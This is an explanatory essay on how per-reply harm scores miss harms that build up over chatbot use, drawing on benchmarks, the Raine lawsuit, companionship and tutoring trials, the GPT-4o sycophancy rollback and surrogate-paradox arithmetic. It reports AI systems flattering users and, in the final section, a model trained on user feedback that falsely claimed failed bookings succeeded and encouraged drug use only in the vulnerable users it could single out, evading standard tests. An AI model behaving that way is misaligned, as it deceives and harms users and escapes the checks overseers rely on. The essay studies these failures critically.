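An overall rank can also hide a specific weakness. In ten of the scripts, the teenager builds up a relationship with the chatbot and then appeals to loyalty or secrecy. The model that ranked first in conversation received a negative score on six of these scripts, and across all 13 models, 70% of the scores on them were negative. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because when a human scored 150 of the same responses and conversations, the judge was harsher than the human in 38 of the 40 cases where they disagreed.

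*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. A language model played the user in conversations of up to six exchanges, adapting its messages to the replies. A judge read each whole conversation and decided whether a particular behaviour occurred. The benchmark has 809 such behaviours, some desirable and some harmful, and the researchers ran 48,540 conversations.

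The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the conversations that tested for that. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On physical health, for example, where harmful behaviour included overconfident diagnosis, the two rates were 72.9% and 34.9%.

One of the case studies shows why the judge needs the whole conversation. A simulated user asks GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between a secure but dull job and an offer in another city. The offer has better prospects but would mean higher rent and less time with family and friends. Terra begins well by offering a way to compare the options and asking what the user can afford. The user gets frustrated and demands a definite answer, and Terra tells them to turn the offer down. When the user challenges this, Terra admits that it was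 too certain and goes back to discussing the trade-offs.

A rater who saw only the last reply would find nothing wrong. Someone scoring each reply separately would see the chatbot tell the user to turn down the offer, but might take that for a direct answer to a direct question. According to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the problem is that the chatbot went from helping with the decision to making it. Some people would disagree, since the user is an adult who insisted on an answer.

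Experts had similar disagreements. When several experts rated the same conversations for four of the behaviours, any two gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the behaviour. The judge matched the majority verdict in 83.3% of cases. Seeing the whole conversation removes one source of error, but people must still decide what counts as harmful.

The low pass rates also don't show how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The simulated conversations had only six exchanges, or 12 messages, while the people in Moore and colleagues' study had sent and received an average of more than 20,000. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say their benchmark measures behaviour that may lead to harm, not harm itself. Only studies that follow real people for weeks can measure the harm.

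### Safeguards that weaken over time

In some long conversations, the replies themselves get worse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many more messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

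A harm score for that late answer could be accurate, but a company that tests its model on thousands of opening messages would never see the answer to score it. This problem is easier to solve than that of mild replies whose harm adds up, because the company can keep its scoring method and apply it to longer conversations.

Long use would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose 99.9% of a chatbot's replies to people in distress are safe, and whether one reply is safe doesn't affect the others. Someone who receives 200 replies then has an 18% chance of at least one unsafe reply. If the safe share falls to 99%, the chance rises to 87%. These percentages are invented, and real failures probably come in clusters. A company that reports results per reply would describe the two chatbots as 99.9% and 99% safe.

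OpenAI also said that some harmful content got through because its classifiers underestimated how severe it was. This is an ordinary scoring error, and the company said it was adjusting its thresholds.

### What the flags added up to in the Raine case

OpenAI published that statement on the day Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old from California, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

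The plaintiffs' *First Amended Complaint* says that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image during the conversations. It says the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. It also says that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded the user's age.

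If these figures are right, the classifier detected a great deal, and the main failure was that nobody acted on the total. A company that looked only at scores above 90% would have counted 23 messages in about seven months, or roughly one every nine days. A weekly count for each user would have shown a teenager's situation rapidly getting worse, and the system already had the data to produce one.

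Courthouse News quotes the parents as saying that the last image their son sent received a score of 0% for self-harm risk. That score covered only the image, and someone who knew what he had written over the previous months would have judged the image very differently.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its answer to the court, called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. The company said that ChatGPT had directed the teen to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it.

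Both sides' counts could be accurate. A reply that recommends a crisis line would receive an excellent score, and 100 of them would raise the average for the whole chat history. Those replies show that the safeguard often worked, but not how the other replies affected him, or whether the hundredth recommendation had any more effect than the first. Neither the flags nor the referrals can answer the court's question, which is what would have happened without ChatGPT, or with a version that had behaved differently.

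The lawsuit is ongoing. Among other measures, the family wants ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when the user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). A single message would trigger that rule, but the complaint's strongest evidence about OpenAI's monitoring is a trend over four months. OpenAI also faces many other cases, including new complaints that eight state attorneys general and several private plaintiffs filed within one week in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

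### Carrying a warning into the next conversation

A request that would seem alarming in one conversation may look ordinary if the user makes it in a new one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a change meant to deal with this. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, but only if they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The company also trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up within a single conversation.

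This approximates a score that depends on the whole history. The summary keeps the few facts that could change the meaning of the next message, so the system doesn't need to store and reread every earlier one.

OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
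| Within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

OpenAI did not publish the rates before and after, so these figures are hard to interpret. If a 50% improvement means that the rate of safe responses rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. If it means a rise of 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long self-harm tests, nine months after OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so the failure rate in real conversations was probably lower.

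A summary can also be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT wary of someone in several conversations, while an error in a single reply usually affects only one. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred in everyday chats, but most of those chats would never involve a summary.

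The change could have helped with the pattern the Raines describe, in which explicit signs of danger built up over months. It would do much less for most of the people in Moore and colleagues' study, because OpenAI limited this work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Someone who hears every day that their theory will transform physics, and never mentions hurting anyone, would probably have no safety summary.

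## What do weeks of chatbot use do that no single reply shows?

The chat histories that Moore and colleagues collected can't show what weeks of warm or flattering replies do to a person, because the users chose their own chatbot and how much to talk to it. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign how each person's chatbot behaves, then follow everyone long enough for an effect to build up. Two large trials have each done this for four weeks.

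### A dial for friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots they call relationship-seeking, which joke, simulate emotion, claim experiences of their own and tell users how much they enjoy their company. If someone mentions a bad day at work, a strongly relationship-seeking chatbot might sympathise and describe a bad day of its own, while one that isn't relationship-seeking might list ways to unwind. A harm classifier would have little reason to flag either reply.

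The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, set the strength of this habit with a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can predict the next word. A steering vector is one more list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

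new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues found the vector using about 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The multiplier λ sets the dose. At 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves normally. A dose of +1 adds the vector once, and −1 subtracts it once. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

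Users can override a chatbot's instructions to be friendly, though giving instructions would have been simpler than steering the model. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 for the steered model. In a separate study of 297 people, perceived friendliness rose steadily with the strength of the steering, and the replies remained coherent.

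The vector also changed how much the model flattered people. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Participants on a high dose therefore got more flattery along with more warmth, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### Twenty conversations compared with one

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the dose, the topic (the person's emotional life or UK policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

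The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (doses above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below 0) in the four-week trial.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 points |
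| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Believes AI systems are conscious | +4.9 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The warmer versions' lead in engagingness shrank by 62%. Their ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cooler versions, which didn't try to befriend people, rose by about 0.19. So roughly half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cooler versions.

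Attachment didn't decline along with enjoyment. The sadness in the fourth row, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*, rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

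A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on people's intention to seek AI companionship or their belief that AI systems were conscious. A one-session test would therefore have missed the changes in both that came with longer use.

The two health scores combine standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out more than a very small average benefit or harm over the month.

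The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than people who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the policy group was better off than those one-time users. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations did no direct damage, but that people who had them missed a benefit they could have gained from other conversations. The comparison with one-time users is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

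Kirk and colleagues also sorted individual participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their separation distress rose or fell. For 23%, distress rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependency. The warmer versions produced one additional person with this pattern for every 23 users, and one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. Random fluctuation would put some people in this category, but it should do so equally for both kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't explain the difference. A larger concern is that the category doesn't establish clinical dependency, since it can include someone whose sadness on Fridays rose by only a few points.

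### What first impressions reward

People found the chatbot most engaging, grew most attached to it and most wanted its future companionship at a moderate dose of about 0.5. At a dose of 1, they liked it less and grew less attached to it, perhaps because its emotional displays and claims of lived experience put them off.

A developer who chose the dose by asking raters which version they found most engaging after one short conversation would choose a dose near 0.5, which is also where users become most attached. Developers usually collect preference ratings in much this way, and commercial models may already be approaching that dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model behaved like their own model at a dose of 0.28. Scores had been rising by about one point a year on a 10-point scale. The researchers suggest that training on short-term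 preferences could explain the trend, although the trial didn't test this.

First impressions exaggerate the appeal of warmth, which can change a developer's decision. Suppose a warm version of a chatbot is also less accurate, and users count the lost accuracy as 6 points (an invented figure). The warm version would win by 5 points after the first conversation but lose by 2 after the twentieth.

Collecting the ratings later would solve only part of the problem. If warmth did not reduce accuracy, the warm version would still score higher after twenty conversations, by 4 points instead of 11. Whenever it is collected, a rating of how engaging a chatbot is does not measure loneliness or emotional health, which warmth did not improve, or separation distress, which warmth made worse.

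The participants were paid volunteers who talked for a few minutes a day, mostly on set topics, to a model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. People who seek out an AI companion and talk to it for hours might respond more strongly. Kirk and colleagues also note that their general sample provides little evidence about people who are already vulnerable.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

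In the other four-week trial, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person a medium (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

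Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked to ChatGPT. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28. People who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and were more dependent on the chatbot. ChatGPT may have caused this, or people having a lonely month may have turned to it more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that can't account for changes during the month, such as a friend moving away.

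The random assignment supports more modest conclusions. For the same amount of daily use, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.11 points on scales that ran up to 4 or 5. These advantages shrank or disappeared among people who talked for longer.

Even this comparison isn't entirely random, because the medium affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day by text and 6.2 with the expressive voice, so matching people at six minutes a day, for example, may compare keen text users with ordinary voice users.

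Fang and colleagues also ran classifiers over the individual replies. About 47% of text replies were classified as empathetic, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text replies were also the most likely to remind people of the value of human relationships. A company that scored single replies for supportiveness would have chosen text, even though text users fared slightly worse for the same amount of use. This analysis was exploratory and has the same problem with time, but it provides no evidence that people who received more supportive replies fared better over the month.

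Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare versions of it but can't show whether people would have been better off without it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the 28 days, as did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused both changes.

Longer follow-up is also inconclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice. Among those who kept using them, the intensity of earlier use had almost no direct association with later wellbeing (coefficient −0.02, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). The study does report an indirect link, in which sustained companionship is associated with less human contact, which is in turn associated with lower wellbeing. As in the Fang trial, people chose how much to use the chatbots, so something else could explain both associations.

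### Right answers and lower marks

The effects on loneliness are small and uncertain. Learning is easier to test, because an exam can measure what someone can do without the chatbot. A student who asks for the solution to one algebra problem loses very little. If she asks for the solution to every problem, each reply may still be correct and harmless, but she could reach the exam without having practised.

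Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this at a large high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025). According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

One group practised with textbooks and notes alone. A second also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the first group:

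| Group | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". Success in practice was a poor surrogate for learning. It improved with GPT Base while learning got worse, and more than doubled with GPT Tutor while learning stayed the same. A company using practice success to choose between the two would have correctly picked GPT Tutor, but would have greatly overestimated the benefit of offering either one.

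GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its material from teachers, so the experiment can't show which difference protected the students. GPT-4 also made more mistakes in mathematics than current models do, so its wrong solutions may have caused some of the loss.

### Why the tutoring trials of 2026 disagree

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose which instructors received an assistant based on GPT-4o that could draw on their course materials. Between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual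 threshold. Students with access also took part much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

These results look alarming, but few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, draws attention to a figure in the paper: only about 15% of the students with access ever opened it, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from this 15%, and the share was similar in the matched sections, each user's grade would have had to fall by

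0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would take an average student almost to the bottom of the class, which isn't credible for a tool that many students tried once. Something else probably lowered the grades. Instructors with the assistant may have changed how they taught, or their students may have felt freer to use other chatbots. The drop could also be due to chance, since there were only 30 instructors and some mark more harshly than others. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the assistant's replies affected students.

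The second trial found the opposite. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half of their lessons. They introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. An outside organisation wrote and ran the tests. Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than students in the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49.

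Only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, and 76% asked a question that guided the student towards one. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students' questions seeking a solution fell from 25% of the total in the first week to 10% in the last.

| Trial | Who decided when students used the chatbot | What it usually offered | Later result |
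|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Researchers, for set practice sessions | Answers on request | Test scores 17% lower |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Researchers, for set practice sessions | Hints | No difference |
| Maryland | Students | Direct answers | Grades 0.37 standard deviations lower in matched sections |
| Sierra Leone | Teachers, during lessons | Guiding questions | Test scores 0.26 standard deviations higher |

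The pattern suggests that chatbots do less damage, or some good, when students still have to do the work themselves. In Maryland, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer. But only the Turkish experiment assigned different kinds of chatbot at random, and the other two studies differ in many other ways. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so students there may have had worse alternatives to Gemini than Maryland students had to their assistant. The Sierra Leone trial also tested a whole lesson format, and the pair work or class discussion could have produced some of the gain without any chatbot.

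The difference between schools and universities doesn't fully explain the results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. The instructor-designed tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Supervised exams are better evidence of learning than final grades, which can include homework written with a chatbot's help. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts the Maryland trial with another study by one of its researchers, which found tentative signs that a little AI practice in mathematics might help struggling middle schoolers.

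The gains can also be uneven. Google estimates that students in Sierra Leone who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while those who started one below gained about 0.06. Both groups received mostly guiding questions, and scoring each reply would not have predicted the gap.

### Do users notice?

Students may find it hard to tell when a chatbot is making them worse off, which would make their ratings less likely to correct some of these problems. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a study of 26,000 Chinese students in which AI users scored about 20% lower in exams than non-users. The researchers suggest that students may experience a "deceptive sense of fluency" because AI makes the work feel effortless. The AI users may already have differed from the other students, so the 20% gap isn't necessarily the effect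 of using AI. But if the researchers' explanation is right, students will be most satisfied with a chatbot when it leaves them the least to do.

Users also misjudge what a chatbot knows about them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, but participants still rated the relationship-seeking ones among them as 13 points more personalised.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and academic collaborators, is the largest study of how users rate potentially harmful conversations. The researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements with the chatbot's, or leading them to act against their own values. In one group of conversations, users asked what to text a romantic interest and sent Claude's wording unchanged, over 50 to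 100 exchanges, each of which might have contained good advice.

Severe cases were rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. Moderate and severe cases of the three risks together appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of risk. Among conversations with signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, the share was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted or made a judgement against their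 own values.

The comparison can't quite show that people notice bad actions but not false beliefs, because of how the researchers identified the cases. Often the only sign in a transcript that someone acted against their values is that they came back and said so, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". People who write that will naturally give a thumbs down. Someone who sent a message that damaged a friendship, but never connected the damage with the chatbot, would not be in this group. The low ratings show that people who regret following advice mark it down, but not how many people with reason to regret it ever do.

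Users may also give good ratings to conversations with a risk of disempowerment for other reasons, such as being pleased to get a clear answer about a painful problem. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of what a more careful chatbot would have said to the same person. They also studied single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone from one week to the next.

In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On the rating scales, people who used the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced that they were right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other version. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more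 likely to want to use it again.

The ratings therefore favoured the version that made reconciliation less likely. Whether this left people worse off depends on the conflict, because some may have been in the right and had nothing to repair. The study also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, and many would presumably calm down by the next day. If they returned to the same chatbot whenever they quarrelled with someone, as their answers suggest they might, the effect would have less time to wear off.

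### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how favourable ratings helped a sycophantic model pass the company's checks. On 25 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

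OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the update did well in automated evaluations and that the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

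In this case users did notice, and many complained publicly within days. They could easily compare the new version with the less flattering one they had used the week before. Someone whose chatbot has always flattered them can't make that comparison. The withdrawal only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model that produced most of the flattering chat histories Moore and colleagues studied.

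## How can lowering item scores leave people worse off?

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update because the measures it trusted looked good. Harm scores can mislead a company in the same way. The average harm score of what people receive can fall while they end up worse off. This can happen because the reduction doesn't reach the people most at risk, because something more harmful replaces the removed items, because a chatbot learns to do harm that its judge overlooks, or because the removed items were helping.

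### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart, and they are more likely to die suddenly. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the expectation that suppressing these extra beats with a drug would save lives.

The researchers first gave each patient one of three drugs and checked whether it suppressed the extra beats. It did for 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and only these entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned each to an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already improved the measure for everyone in the main trial.

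According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final totals, according to Journal Watch, were 63 of 755 and 26 of 743, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The researchers did not know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

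Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named reversals of this kind the "surrogate paradox". Under their strict definition, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate leads to a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the criteria statisticians had proposed. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a surrogate can be associated with better outcomes and still give the wrong direction for a treatment's effect. CAST clearly fits this looser description, but it is less certain whether it fits the strict one, because nobody knew whether suppressing the extra beats did any good by itself.

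A treatment can improve a surrogate and still worsen the outcome if it also affects the outcome by a separate route. This presumably happened in CAST, where the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also had a lethal effect. A feed could cause a much milder reversal. If a platform replaces dieting videos with football clips so gripping that a teenager sleeps an hour less, her total harm score falls but she may feel worse.

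A surrogate can also look more useful than it is because it shares a cause with the outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing, so getting people to watch more does less for subscriptions than the correlation suggests. Similarly, a bad month may lead a teenager to see more flagged posts and also make her feel worse. Removing the posts would then help her less than a survey implied. A company that overestimates the benefit may accept side effects that outweigh the actual benefit.

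### Fewer items on average, more for the vulnerable

The paradox can also arise because the people whose exposure falls are not the people whom the items hurt most. Suppose a platform changes its ranking to reduce flagged dieting videos. For 90% of users, the number they see in a week falls from 10 to 6, and each video does them 0.01 units of harm. The other 10% are vulnerable. Each video does them 1 unit of harm, and the number they see rises from 10 to 12. (These numbers are invented.)

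| | Flagged items before | Flagged items after | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users (90%) | 10 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Vulnerable users (10%) | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Average over everyone | 10 | 6.6 | 1.09 | 1.254 |

The average number of flagged items falls by about a third, while average harm rises by 0.164 units, or 15%. This meets even the strict definition, since every flagged video does some harm to whoever sees it. The general formula is

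change in average harm = (average harm per item × average change in items) + covariance

The covariance is positive when exposure rises, or falls least, among the people whom items hurt most. In the example, the first term is 0.109 × (−3.4), or about −0.371, which is the improvement a company would predict if it knew only the averages. The covariance is about +0.535, which more than cancels that improvement. The reduction for most users prevents so little harm that an average increase of 0.36 videos per vulnerable user would offset it.

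A platform could cause such a split by learning to show fewer dieting videos to people who skip them and more to people who watch to the end. Removing the best-known dieting accounts could have the same effect. Most people would stop coming across the topic, but those most drawn to it might search for smaller accounts, and the ranking system would learn from their searches. Bibaut and colleagues describe a hypothetical commercial equivalent, in which a change greatly increases viewing among subscribers who would have stayed anyway but slightly reduces it among those likely to cancel. Average viewing rises, but the service loses subscribers.

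An average can mislead even if nobody's exposure rises. The dissatisfied teenagers in Meta's study saw 43% of the body-focused content. If age-restricted content was split the same way, Meta could have achieved the halving it later announced by removing posts only from other teenagers' feeds. The most affected teenagers would then have been neither better nor worse off.

Breaking the average down by group would expose the problem in the table, but it would miss some other reversals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes an individual version of the paradox, which occurs when the number of people a treatment harms is larger than the number whose surrogate gets worse plus the number for whom a better surrogate means a worse outcome. In the extreme case, the last two numbers are both zero and the treatment still harms some people, which requires an effect that bypasses the surrogate.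 A platform in that position would see harm scores fall or stay the same for every user, so a breakdown by group would not reveal the harm.

Statisticians have found conditions that rule out the paradox for averages. Those in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) can be tested because they involve only observed data. But the data must include the outcome, so a platform that records harm scores and never asks people how they are doing could not apply them.

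### What fills the gap

The feed in the earlier example has twenty dieting videos. Each video does 0.1 units of harm, and each pair on the same theme adds 0.05. The feed also contains one post in which a former patient bluntly describes what starving did to her body. A classifier scores this post 0.9 because of its graphic detail. The post upsets this reader, doing her 0.5 units of harm, and forms no pairs with the dieting videos.

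The platform removes the post and replaces it with the next item in the ranking, a twenty-first dieting video. The video scores only 0.1 by itself, but it forms a pair with each of the other twenty, and each pair adds 0.05. It therefore does 0.1 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.1 units of harm.

| Feed | Summed score | Items scoring above 0.8 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty dieting videos and the recovery post | 2.9 | 1 | 12.0 |
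| Twenty-one dieting videos | 2.1 | 0 | 12.6 |

The summed score falls by 0.8 and the platform has one fewer violation to report, but harm rises by 0.6. For a reader whose feed contained no dieting videos, the same swap would reduce harm by 0.4. The swap breaks even at eight dieting videos, so whether the removal helps depends on how many the feed contains, which neither item's score includes. If the recovery post did the reader some good, removing it would leave them even worse off.

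This reversal is only as credible as the assumption that repetition does extra harm. If harm simply added up, which is also consistent with the stress data from the Boston bombings, the replacement would reduce harm from 0.5 units to 0.1.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) shows that the choice of replacement can affect people. In this large field experiment, consenting social media users had their feeds altered by one of five ranking systems. One system replaced posts about political or social issues, another added news, and a third recommended content that challenged political stereotypes. Polarisation fell significantly, and there were also significant changes in positive experiences on the platform and time spent active on it. The other seven main outcomes chosen in advance, including mental health, did not change significantly. The experiment is evidence that carefully chosen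 posts can do some good, but it doesn't test what happens when a platform removes a post and lets the ranking system fill the space. The case for harm by replacement therefore still rests mainly on arithmetic.

### Training a chatbot against a judge

Training a chatbot strengthens any behavior that earns a reward and that the judge misses, whereas a feed that replaces one post with another isn't optimized to get past the classifier.

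Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. In another, they asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The other two settings involved advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and questions about politics.

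Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so. It also learned to say that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged their destructive habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

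A harm that affects so few people is easy to miss. If the model failed everyone in the 2% and nobody else, a check of 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding no bad replies. A standard test might never find any, because its questions wouldn't contain the hints that set off the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the model trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original. Even models trained entirely on users who rewarded harmful replies often scored about the same.

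The researchers next tried filtering the training data. They used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to label each conversation and discarded the ones labelled harmful. They tried several versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and discarded everything above 2, and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

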